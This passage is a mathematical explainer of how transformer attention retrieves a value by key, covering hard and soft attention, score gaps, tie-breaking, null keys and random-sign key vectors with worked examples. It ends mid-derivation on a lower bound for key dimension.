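# Table lookup in transformers: retrieving a value by key with hard and soft attention

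## What does it mean for a transformer to look up a value in a table?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and moves information between positions in that sequence using an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models. The paper describes attention in database terms. Attention compares a *query* with the keys in a set of *key–value* pairs and returns a weighted sum of the values, where each weight depends on how well the query fits the corresponding key. If nearly all the weight falls on one pair, attention acts as a table lookup, which takes a key and returns the value stored with it.

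If a table has the keys a, b, c, d and the values 5, 7, 2, 9, a query for c should return 2. A dictionary in a programming language either finds the key or reports that it is missing. An attention layer instead compares the query with every key at once and mixes the values according to the results. The vectors that stand for the four letters and the rule that turns comparisons into weights determine whether the layer returns 2, something close to 2, or the useless plain average of 5.75.

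### From symbols to scores

A transformer works on vectors, so its first step turns each symbol into one. A *token* is an item from a fixed vocabulary: a word or part of a word in a language model, a single letter or number in the small table. The token $w_i$ at position $i$ has a vector of its own, its embedding, and a second vector, the *position encoding*, records where the token stands. The network adds the two:

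$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(w_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i)$$

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, point out that attention by itself ignores the order of the key–value pairs, so a transformer of their design could not tell *abab* from *aabb* without position encodings. Vaswani and colleagues encoded positions as sines and cosines at many frequencies. Hand-built transformers can use simpler encodings. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, lists $i$, $i^2$ and $1/i$ among the options.

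The attention layer then applies three matrices, which produce a query at position $i$ and a key and a value at every position $j$:

$$q_i = W^Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W^K x_j, \qquad v_j = W^V x_j$$

Each matrix can select part of a vector. If some coordinates of $x_j$ hold a code for the letter c and others hold a code for the number 2, then $W^K$ can copy out the code for c and $W^V$ the code for 2. "Key" can mean either the table's key, here the letter c, or the key *vector* $k_j$ that represents it inside the layer. Similarly, "value" can mean either the number 2 or the value vector that represents it.

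The layer scores each key against the query with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of coordinates in a key vector, 64 in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{m}$ because they suspected that large scores would leave gradients too small to learn from. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $m$, so scores tend to be larger when keys have more coordinates. The division matters little for a lookup. It shrinks every score by the same factor, so it never changes which key scores highest, and anyone building the layer by hand can cancel it by multiplying the queries by $\sqrt{m}$.

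Finally a weighting function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are never negative and add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The sum runs over the positions that $i$ can attend to. Language models usually exclude later positions by setting their scores to $-\infty$, which gives them weight 0. The layer then adds $c_i$ to $x_i$ and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. This network processes each position separately, so it can clean up what attention retrieved but cannot retrieve anything from other positions.

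### Soft and hard attention

The usual weighting function is softmax. With a *temperature* $\tau > 0$ it reads

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_{i\ell}/\tau}}$$

and the standard version has $\tau = 1$. A lower temperature stretches the differences between scores and so concentrates the weight on the best match. But it never gets all the way there. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, note that a softmax weight cannot be exactly 0 unless the position is masked, nor exactly 1 unless only one position is visible. They consider this appropriate for translation, where a word in one language often corresponds loosely to several in another. For tasks with discrete answers, such as arithmetic, logic or reading a table, it is a nuisance: some of every wrong value leaks into the output.

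Theorists therefore often replace softmax with *hard attention*, which gives weight only to positions with the highest score. Let $I$ be the set of those positions. The variants differ only in how they treat ties:

- **Average-hard attention** gives each position in $I$ the weight $1/|I|$.
- **Leftmost unique-hard attention** gives weight 1 to the first position in $I$.
- **Rightmost unique-hard attention** gives weight 1 to the last position in $I$.

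Suppose we choose the vectors for the small table badly, so that the query for c scores 2, 5, 5 and 1 against the keys a, b, c and d. Keys b and c tie, and the weights and returned values are as follows.

| Weighting | a | b | c | d | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.0241 | 0.4835 | 0.4835 | 0.0089 | 4.55 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.0012 | 0.4993 | 0.4993 | 0.0002 | 4.50 |
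| Average-hard | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Leftmost unique-hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Rightmost unique-hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only rightmost attention returns the correct 2, because c happens to be to the right of b. Lowering the softmax temperature $\tau$ towards 0 does not help either, because softmax then approaches average-hard attention, which still splits the weight between the tied keys. When no keys tie for the highest score, all three hard variants give the same weights.

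Two papers with opposite aims introduced hard attention into the theory of transformers. In one, Pérez and colleagues wanted to show that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. At each simulated step, their construction has to recover the symbol most recently written on a particular cell of the tape, which is a lookup. Hard attention lets the transformer attend directly to the right position. It also keeps the arithmetic within the rational numbers, whereas the exponentials in softmax generally produce irrational ones. Their version divides the weight equally among positions tied for the highest score, so researchers now call it average-hard attention (or sometimes "saturated" attention).

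In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) studied attention that gives all the weight to one position, the first in case of a tie. He proved that a transformer with this kind of attention cannot decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, or whether a string of brackets closes correctly, once the strings are long enough. He also proved a limit on how far one input symbol can move the output under soft attention, which matters for correcting lookup errors. Both papers called their version "hard attention", so in the older literature the term can mean either one.

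Hard attention is a reasonable idealisation of some attention heads, the units that each run their own attention within a layer. Hahn conceded that soft attention is easier to train, but cited analyses of trained transformers in which the most important heads clearly focus on a few positions. This does not show that those heads do exact lookups, since "a few positions" can be several, and even a small weight on a wrong entry changes the sum.

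### The score gap

Under softmax the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores: position $j$ gets $e^{(s_{ij}-s_{i\ell})/\tau}$ times the weight of position $\ell$. So the quantity to watch is how far the winner stands above the rest. Yang, Chiang and colleagues say that a list of scores has *gap* $\gamma$ if every score below the maximum is below it by at least $\gamma$:

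$$s_j \neq \max_\ell s_\ell \;\Longrightarrow\; s_j \le \max_\ell s_\ell - \gamma$$

In this report, $\gamma$ is the largest number for which that holds, which is the difference between the highest score and the next-highest distinct score. For the scores 2, 5, 5, 1, $\gamma$ is 3 because the definition ignores ties, but the lookup fails because two positions share the highest score. A lookup requires a single best position as well as a gap below it. Yang and colleagues call a list with a single best position *tieless*.

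Hard attention selects the position with the highest score, however small the gap $\gamma$ between that score and the next highest, provided the arithmetic can represent the gap. Soft attention at temperature $\tau$ gives that position $e^{\gamma/\tau}$ times the weight of the position with the next-highest score, so doubling the gap has the same effect on this ratio as halving the temperature.

### Index lookup and dictionary lookup

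The task comes in two forms. In *index lookup*, the key is a position $p$, and the task is to return the symbol at that position. If the input is the sequence 5, 7, 2, 9 and $p = 3$, the answer is 2. Yang and colleagues' *Cookbook* defines index lookup for all positions at once. Each position $i$ holds an encoding of its own index, a value $v_i$, and an encoding of the index $q_i$ to look up, and the layer should output $v_{q_i}$ at every $i$. Fetching the symbol just before the current one is the special case $q_i = i-1$.

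In *dictionary lookup* the key is a token. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) defines the task over a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. The input contains $n$ pairs of a key and a value, both from that vocabulary, followed by a target key. No two pairs have the same key, so $n$ is at most $N$. The correct output is the value paired with the target, whatever order the pairs come in. The target always occurs among the keys, so the task does not include reporting a missing key, as an ordinary dictionary would have to.

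The definition allows a key and its value either to share one position in the input or to occupy two neighbouring positions. The small table and its query take up five positions in the first layout and nine in the second. Hampe and colleagues chose the shared layout to represent the case where earlier layers have already brought each key and value together. In the other layout, the transformer still has to bring them together, which affects the number of layers a lookup needs.

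Four keys are too few to show what a lookup requires, so the large example has $N = 1{,}000$ possible keys. This is the vocabulary size in Hampe and colleagues' main tests, where each dictionary held $n = 100$ pairs. The key vectors must distinguish all 1,000 tokens because any 100 of them might appear in the same dictionary. The number of wrong values that can contribute to a soft lookup's result, however, depends on the 100 entries present.

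In both forms the table is part of the input, so if someone changes the 2 beside c to an 8, the correct answer becomes 8 with no change to the model. This differs from recalling facts that a model learned in training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) classifies questions such as the capital of a country as "parametric knowledge retrieval", because the query and the model's own knowledge are enough to answer them. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of memory by where the information is stored. Parametric memory is in the model's weights (its learned parameters, not the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$), and activation memory is in the states that the model produces while reading, which for a transformer are the stored key and value vectors. Table lookup, as used here, concerns only activation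 memory.

### Why theorists set the weights by hand

Much of what is known about lookup comes from transformers whose weights were chosen by hand instead of learned. A theorist writes down the matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ and proves that the resulting network gives the right answer on every table of a certain size. This is a result about *expressivity*, because it shows that some setting of the weights lets a transformer with a given number of layers and coordinates do the task. It does not show whether training would find that setting, which is a question of *trainability*.

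A transformer may be capable of a computation but very hard to train to perform it. As Hampe and colleagues recount, Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a multi-layer transformer can compute whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, yet training one to do so successfully has required carefully designed, multi-stage curricula. Chiang and Cholak's construction uses soft attention, so it does not contradict Hahn's theorem about hard attention. Pérez and colleagues likewise warn that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Their proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, and they show that it fails on hardware that stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

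Impossibility proofs have more direct consequences for training. If no setting of the weights lets a transformer of a given size look up every table correctly, no amount of data or optimisation will produce one that does. Constructions have weaker implications, but they provide a size that is known to be enough and a specific mechanism that researchers can look for in trained models.

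## When is a lookup exact under hard attention?

The simplest hand-built lookup gives every possible key a coordinate of its own. Number the keys from 1 to $N$, and let $e_k$ be the one-hot vector with a 1 in coordinate $k$ and zeros elsewhere. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues give each position $j$ a vector with three blocks:

$$x_j = \begin{bmatrix} e_{r_j} \\ e_{h_j} \\ v_j \end{bmatrix}$$

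Here $r_j$ is the number of the key that position $j$ requests, $h_j$ is the number of the key that it holds, and $v_j$ is the value stored with that key. They write this for index lookup, where $h_j = j$, but the same layout works when the keys are tokens. Each of the three projection matrices copies out one block:

$$W^Q = \begin{bmatrix} I_N & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I_N & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

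The query at position $i$ is therefore $e_{r_i}$ and the key vector at position $j$ is $e_{h_j}$. Their dot product is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = e_{r_i} \cdot e_{h_j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_j = r_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Take the small table again, with keys a, b, c, d and values 5, 7, 2, 9, followed by a query for c. Each position now has a vector of nine numbers. The entry for c sits at position 3 and has the vector $(0,0,0,0 \mid 0,0,1,0 \mid 2)$, whose first block is empty because an entry requests nothing. The query sits at position 5 and has the vector $(0,0,1,0 \mid 0,0,0,0 \mid 0)$, because it holds neither a key nor a value. Applying $W^Q$ at position 5 gives $(0,0,1,0)$. The dot products of this query with the five key vectors are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and dividing them by $\sqrt{m} = 2$ turns the 1 into 0.5. Hard attention gives position 3 all the weight, and the layer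 returns

$$0 \cdot 5 + 0 \cdot 7 + 1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 9 + 0 \cdot 0 = 2.$$

The drawback is that the key dimension $m$ equals $N$, the number of possible keys, even if a particular table contains only a few of them. In the large example, with 1,000 possible keys and 100 entries, every key vector needs 1,000 coordinates and every position needs 2,001. Choosing different vectors can't reduce the key dimension if every wrong key must score exactly 0, because $N$ non-zero, mutually orthogonal vectors need at least $N$ dimensions.

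### One highest score is enough

Under hard attention, retrieval is exact whenever the position with the wanted key has the highest score and no other position ties with it. That position then gets weight 1, and the layer copies its value unchanged. The other scores don't need to be 0, since scores of 1 and 0.99 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0.

The two scores must still differ after rounding. In 16-bit floating point, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a score of 0.9999 rounds to 1 and ties with a score of exactly 1.

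Many sets of keys meet this condition without being orthogonal. Suppose the key vectors are all different, all have the same length $L$, and the query is equal to the wanted key vector $k_*$. Then the wanted key scores $k_* \cdot k_* = L^2$. For any other key $k_j$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$k_* \cdot k_j \le \|k_*\| \, \|k_j\| = L^2,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $k_j$ points in the same direction as $k_*$. Two vectors with the same direction and the same length are the same vector, and we assumed that the keys differ. So every other key scores strictly less than $L^2$, and the lookup is exact.

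Expanding the squared distance between two keys also shows how much less:

$$L^2 - k_* \cdot k_j = \tfrac{1}{2} \|k_* - k_j\|^2$$

The gap in the dot products is half the squared distance from the wanted key to its nearest neighbour. For one-hot keys the squared distance is always 2, which gives the gap of 1 found above. The same expansion shows that if all keys have equal length, hard attention returns the value of the key nearest to the query, even when the query is not one of the keys. A slightly inaccurate query therefore still retrieves the right entry.

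Four keys fit into two coordinates if a, b, c and d are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The query for c then scores $-1$, 0, 1 and 0, and the layer returns 2 as before, although a and c are not orthogonal. Hampe and colleagues do this for any $N$ by spacing the keys evenly around a circle. The matching dot product is 1 and no other exceeds $1 - 1/N^2$, so two coordinates are enough for all 1,000 keys of the large example. But neighbouring keys are then so close that the gap between their attention scores is only 0.000010, and the number of bits per coordinate has to grow with $\log N$ to keep them apart. Nearly orthogonal keys lie between these extremes, with fewer coordinates than one-hot keys and a much wider gap than keys on a circle.

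The proof requires the key vectors to have equal length. Suppose we do an index lookup on the sequence 5, 7, 2, 9 and use the position number as a one-coordinate key. A query for position 3 gives the four positions scores of 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the layer selects position 4 and returns 9 instead of 2. Any positive query would also select position 4, because the longest key always scores highest.

An extra coordinate fixes this. Give each key the coordinates $(j, -j^2/2)$ and the query for position $p$ the coordinates $(p, 1)$. The score becomes

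$$pj - \tfrac{1}{2}j^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(p-j)^2,$$

which is highest at $j = p$ and nowhere else. For $p = 3$ the four scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), which studies how transformers map one string to another, uses twice this score, $2pj - j^2$, and proves that the correct position leads by at least 1 when $p$ and $j$ are whole numbers. The same trick works for keys of any dimension: subtracting half of each key's squared length from its score makes the nearest key score highest. The new keys still have unequal lengths and are not orthogonal, so neither property is necessary. Each is merely sufficient when the query equals the wanted key.

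### Repeated keys

Everything so far assumes that the wanted key occurs once. Suppose someone updates the small table by appending a second entry for c, with the value 8. With one-hot keys, both entries for c score 1, and average-hard attention returns $(2+8)/2 = 5$. This is particularly misleading because 5 is the value of a.

In many algorithms the right answer is the most recent entry, as in the Turing machine simulation by Pérez and colleagues. Averaging tied entries also requires more precision, even if a later part of the network can use the average. When $t$ positions tie, each gets a weight of $1/t$. Bates (2026) points out in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* that such fractions in that simulation need more bits as the sequence grows.

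Yang and colleagues break ties by adding one coordinate to each query and key. The query's new coordinate is $\gamma$, the gap between matching and non-matching scores, and the key's is $t(j)$, which depends on the position $j$. Either $t(j) = -1/j$ or $t(j) = j/n$ favours the most recent match, and reversing the sign favours the earliest. With $n = 5$ entries, $\gamma = 1$ and a mask that hides the query's own position, the scores for c are as follows.

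| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | a | b | c | d | c |
| Value | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Score without tie-breaking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with $j/n$ added | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Score with $-1/j$ added | −1 | −0.5 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.8 |

Both versions pick position 5 and return 8.

The added term must be small enough that a late non-matching entry cannot score higher than an early match. Over positions 1 to $n$, both $-1/j$ and $j/n$ vary by $1 - 1/n$, so multiplying either by $\gamma$ gives a term that varies by less than $\gamma$. Every non-matching score starts at least $\gamma$ below the matching one, so it stays lower after the term is added. With a larger multiplier, a non-matching entry can score highest. If we used $6j/n$ in the same table, a query for d would score 5.8 at position 4 and 6 at position 5, and the layer would return 8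 instead of 9.

Tie-breaking replaces a tie with a small gap. The scores of two adjacent matching entries differ by $\gamma/n$ with the $j/n$ term, but by as little as $\gamma/(n(n-1))$ with the $-1/j$ term. For 100 entries and $\gamma = 1$, those gaps are 0.01 and about 0.0001. However, the $-1/j$ term does not depend on $n$, so a model can compute it without the input length. Hard attention can use either gap if the numbers have enough bits, but such small gaps are a serious problem under softmax.

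Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, avoid these small differences. They wanted a transformer that could simulate a Turing machine for $T$ steps and still give correct answers after small changes to its weights, which rules out relying on the exact values of tiny numbers. They write each step number in binary, and find the last step that wrote to a given cell by a binary search over those bits:

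1. One attention layer checks whether any earlier step wrote to the cell.
2. One layer for each bit then works out the number of the latest such step, starting with the most significant bit. It looks for a step that wrote to the cell, agrees with the bits found so far and has a 1 as its next bit. If there is one, the next bit of the answer is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. A last layer looks up the step with that number and copies the symbol it wrote.

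In the small table, c is at positions 3 and 5, or 011 and 101 in binary. One of these positions begins with 1, so the first bit of the answer is 1. Neither begins with 11, so the second bit is 0. One begins with 101, so the third bit is 1 and the search ends at position 5. Several positions may tie during the search, but they all carry the value 1, so their average is also 1. The search needs one layer for each bit. Bates, who turned this construction into working code, needs nine self-attention layers for a machine that runs for up to 100 steps: one to check for an earlier write, seven for the bits and one to fetch the symbol.

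### When the query matches itself

In the one-hot layout, the query's own position scores 0 because it holds no key. This requires a separate block for requests, which Hampe and colleagues leave out to keep the vectors short. Each of their entries contains a code for the key and a code for the value, and the final position contains the target key's code followed by zeros. $W^Q$ and $W^K$ both select the first half of the vector, so the query at the final position matches its own key vector and the right entry's key vector equally well.

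Two positions now share the highest score, so each gets weight ½. The final position contributes only zeros, so the layer retrieves half of the stored value, and Hampe and colleagues compensate by putting a 2 into $W^V$. If the values were plain numbers, the query for c would give $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = 1$, which the factor of 2 restores to 2. Their own construction would give the same answer without the factor, because the model picks the token whose code has the largest dot product with the output, and halving the output halves all of those dot products.

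The doubling works only if exactly one entry matches. If c occurs twice, with values 2 and 8, three positions tie and the layer returns $2 \cdot (2 + 8 + 0)/3 \approx 6.67$, which is neither value nor their average. Breaking ties in favour of the most recent match does worse, because that match is the query itself and the layer returns 0.

A more general fix is a strict mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), which trains transformers that people can read as programs, instead uses a bias that makes attention heads pick the closest key when several match. The bias falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to $1/n$ for one $n$ places away, and a position's bias towards itself is also only $1/n$.

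### Missing keys

Attention weights always add up to 1, so an attention layer has no built-in way to indicate that a key is missing. Its output in that case depends on the keys. With one-hot keys, a query for a fifth letter, e, scores 0 against all four entries and against its own position. All five tie, and average-hard attention returns $(5+7+2+9+0)/5 = 4.6$. With shorter keys of equal length, the layer returns the value of the nearest key present. This is arguably worse, since the output is an ordinary value and nothing marks it as wrong.

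Sometimes the nearest entry is useful even when no key matches exactly. With the score $2pj - j^2$, a request for a position beyond the end of the sequence returns the value at the last position. *Transformers as Transducers* uses this for arithmetic in which results are capped at the largest position number. The transformer adds two numbers, looks up the sum as if it were a position, and takes the position number that the lookup returns.

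A tie-breaking rule can also supply a default when no key matches. Yang and colleagues build a layer that finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. If there was no earlier occurrence, all visible positions score 0, and rightmost attention picks the last of them, the current position, so the layer returns the current symbol. Similarly, attention heads in *Learning Transformer Programs* attend to the first token when no key matches. Such defaults can look like real answers. If the current symbol is A and Yang and colleagues' layer returns A, either an A followed the last earlier A or there was no earlier A.

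Wei and colleagues solve the problem with a *null key*, an extra key that belongs to no entry and has a *null value* of zero. Its score must be lower than that of a match and higher than that of any other entry. They write each key as $w$ bits and replace every 0 with $-1$. Two identical keys then have dot product $w$. Each bit on which two keys differ changes a $+1$ in the sum to a $-1$, so different keys have a dot product of at most $w - 2$. A score of $w - 1$ for the null key therefore lies between the two. To give it this score for every query, they add a coordinate that is 1 in each query, 0 in each ordinary key and $w - 1$ in the null key, whose other coordinates are all 0.

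With three bits, a to e can be written as 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. The scores below are for one query that is in the table and one that is not.

| Query | a | b | c | d | Null key | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (present) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e (missing) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

If 0 can be a stored value, a returned 0 could mean either that value or no match. Wei and colleagues store symbols as one-hot vectors, so a vector of zeros never stands for a symbol, and a separate attention layer also records whether a match exists. This information determines what the network does next. In Bates's version, the network uses the last symbol written to the cell, the symbol on the original tape if nothing has been written, or a blank if there is neither. Bates's code approximates hard attention by multiplying the scores by 9,999 before softmax.

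The size of the gap matters again when a lookup has a null key, because the null key's score must fall inside the gap. For one-hot keys the gap is wide, and a score of ½ works. For 1,000 keys on a circle, the null key's score would have to fall inside a gap of 0.000010. With the score $2pj - j^2$, no fixed score works for the null key, because a match scores $p^2$, which changes with the query. One solution is to include $p^2$ in the query vector, so that the null key can always score $p^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

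Tie-breaking has to fit into the same gap. If the null key scores halfway between a match and the best non-match, and has no tie-breaking term, the multiplier on $-1/j$ or $j/n$ has to be less than $\gamma/2$ instead of $\gamma$. Otherwise a late non-matching entry could outscore the null key when $t(j) = j/n$, or an early match could score below it when $t(j) = -1/j$. *Transformers as Transducers* combines three terms in one score, one for the match, one for breaking ties, and one that places an extra default position between the matching and non-matching ones.

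## How do nearly orthogonal vectors stand in for one-hot keys?

If wrong keys may score slightly above or below 0, instead of exactly 0 as with one-hot keys, many more keys fit into the same number of coordinates. Vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with $m$ coordinates each are *nearly orthogonal* if, for some small $\varepsilon$,

$$x_i \cdot x_i \ge 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x_i \cdot x_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

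One-hot vectors meet this condition with $\varepsilon = 0$, which limits $N$ to at most $m$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ above 0, the largest possible $N$ grows exponentially with $m$.

### Keys from coin flips

We can choose such vectors at random, flipping a fair coin to set each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. Every vector has length exactly 1, since the squares of its $m$ coordinates are each $1/m$. The dot product of two vectors is the number of coordinates where their signs agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by $m$. Two random vectors agree on about half of their coordinates, so their dot product is usually close to 0. For it to be within $\varepsilon = 1/4$ of 0, they must agree on between 37.5% and 62.5% of their coordinates.

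Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms strays far from its mean. Here the sum has $m$ terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ with mean 0, and the inequality gives

$$P\big(|x_i \cdot x_j| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This covers a single pair, and $N$ vectors form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even though pairs that share a vector are related:

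$$P(\text{some pair fails}) \le \frac{N(N-1)}{2} \cdot 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2} < N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most 1 as soon as

$$m \ge \frac{4 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability of failure is then below 1, so at least one choice of signs must work. For $\varepsilon = 1/4$, this takes 443 coordinates for 1,000 keys and 885 for a million. A thousand times as many keys need only twice as many coordinates, because $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$ is twice $\ln 1{,}000$.

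At 443 coordinates, the bound proves that a suitable set of vectors exists but still allows a random draw to fail 97% of the time. The bound is pessimistic, since a normal approximation to the same sums puts the probability of failure below 10%. With 590 coordinates, the proven success rate rises to 99%. It is also easy to check all 499,500 pairs and draw again if any pair fails.

Published versions of this argument use larger constants. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker form of Hoeffding's inequality and requires a success probability of at least 1/2, which gives a key dimension of $8\ln(2N)/\varepsilon^2$. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues give $12k\ln(2N)/\varepsilon^2$ for a failure probability of $1/N^k$. They write that the vectors work with probability "at most"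 one minus the permitted failure rate, but it should be "at least". With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$, the key dimensions are as follows.

| Keys | $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Random signs, $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ | 443 | 885 |
| Random signs, formula of Bhattamishra and colleagues | 973 | 1,858 |
| Random signs, formula of Yang and colleagues | 1,460 | 2,786 |

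By the *Cookbook*'s formula, 1,000 keys would need more coordinates than one-hot vectors do. Part of the difference arises because the formula is for a lower failure probability, but even a failure probability of $1/N$ requires only $6\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates, or 664.

The logarithmic growth of $m$ saves coordinates only when there are many keys. With the sharper formula and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, random sign vectors start to need fewer coordinates than one-hot vectors at about 380 keys. For the four letters of the small table, the formula gives 89 coordinates, while one-hot vectors need 4. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $m$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 1,000 keys need 2,764 coordinates, and random sign vectors become shorter than one-hot vectors only at about 3,200 keys.

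### What the lookup gains

Putting these vectors into the lookup changes very little. Each position holds $x_{r_j}$ and $x_{h_j}$ instead of the one-hot vectors $e_{r_j}$ and $e_{h_j}$, and the three projection matrices copy out the same blocks as before. With 443 coordinates per key, a position in the large example has 887 numbers instead of 2,001. The dot products satisfy

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_{r_i} \cdot x_{h_j} \;\begin{cases} \ge 1 - \varepsilon & \text{if } h_j = r_i \\ \le \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

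The gap between a matching score and a non-matching score is therefore at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below ½ and the wanted key occurs once, it has the highest score and hard attention returns its value exactly. With sign vectors, a match scores exactly 1, so the gap is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$ this bound is 0.75, compared with a gap of 1 for one-hot keys.

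Keys on a circle also give exact lookup under hard attention, but their gap shrinks as $1/N^2$. With random-sign keys, the gap stays at 0.75 or more whether $N$ is a thousand or a million, as long as $m$ grows with $\ln N$.

One benefit of a constant gap is that it tolerates inaccurate queries. A query can miss its key by up to half the distance to the nearest other key and still match it. For 1,000 keys of length 1, that margin is 0.71 with one-hot vectors, at least 0.61 with nearly orthogonal sign vectors, and 0.003 with keys on the circle.

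Sign vectors also simplify the arithmetic. If we multiply them by $\sqrt{m}$, every coordinate becomes 1 or −1 and every dot product is a whole number. A match then scores 443, and no other key scores above 110. The 16-bit format that rounds 0.9999 to 1 represents all of these scores exactly.

The condition also makes missing keys easier to handle, because it limits the overlap between any two of the $N$ possible keys, whether or not they appear in the current table. If the requested key is absent, every entry scores at most ¼, so a null key can score ½ for any $N$, as with one-hot keys.

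After the usual division by $\sqrt{m}$, nearly orthogonal keys have a wider gap in attention scores than one-hot keys, unless the query is scaled up to cancel the division. As the number of keys grows from 1,000 to a million, the gap for sign-vector keys falls only from 0.036 to 0.025. For one-hot keys, it falls from 0.032 to 0.001 because they have many more coordinates.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

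The coin-flip construction is a special case of a much older result. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, says that any $N$ points, in a space of any dimension, have a copy in a space of only $O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log N)$ dimensions with almost the same distances between them. As Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, state it, there is a map $f$ such that for all points $x$ and $y$ in the set,

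$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2.$$

Distances determine dot products if the origin is one of the points, since

$$u \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - \|u-v\|^2\right).$$

For two one-hot vectors, the three squared distances on the right are 1, 1 and 2. Suppose $f$ is linear, so it leaves the origin in place, and changes each of these squared distances by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. Then the dot product of the two images differs from 0 by at most $2\varepsilon$. Applying the lemma to the $N$ one-hot keys and the origin with tolerance $\varepsilon/2$ therefore gives nearly orthogonal keys, whose pairwise dot products are within $\varepsilon$ of 0.

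The map can be a matrix of random signs divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Multiplying this matrix by the one-hot vector $e_i$ gives its $i$-th column, a vector of $m$ random signs with the same scaling, so the coin-flip keys are compressed one-hot keys.

This connection also helps with storage. A million keys with 885 signs each take about 110 megabytes at one bit per sign. That hardly matters for tokens, because a model stores an embedding for every token anyway, but it matters for positions, at least in theory, because a table of $N$ position vectors would make the model grow in proportion to $N$. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid the table with a known derandomisation of the lemma, which replaces the coin flips with a fixed calculation. It produces the $i$-th vector on demand, in polynomial time and with working memory proportional to $\log N$. They use these vectors both as position encodings and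 as embeddings of the index to look up.

### How few coordinates could be enough?

Random signs show that 443 coordinates are enough for 1,000 keys at $\varepsilon = 1/4$. To see how many are necessary, put all the dot products into an $N \times N$ matrix $G$ with $G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, and assume that the keys have length 1. Then $G$ has 1s on its diagonal and entries of size at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere else, so it looks like a slightly disturbed identity matrix. But it has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, because the keys have only $m$ coordinates. The eigenvalues add up to $N$, the sum of the diagonal. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, which is at most $N + N(N-1)\varepsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of $m$ numbers is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares, so

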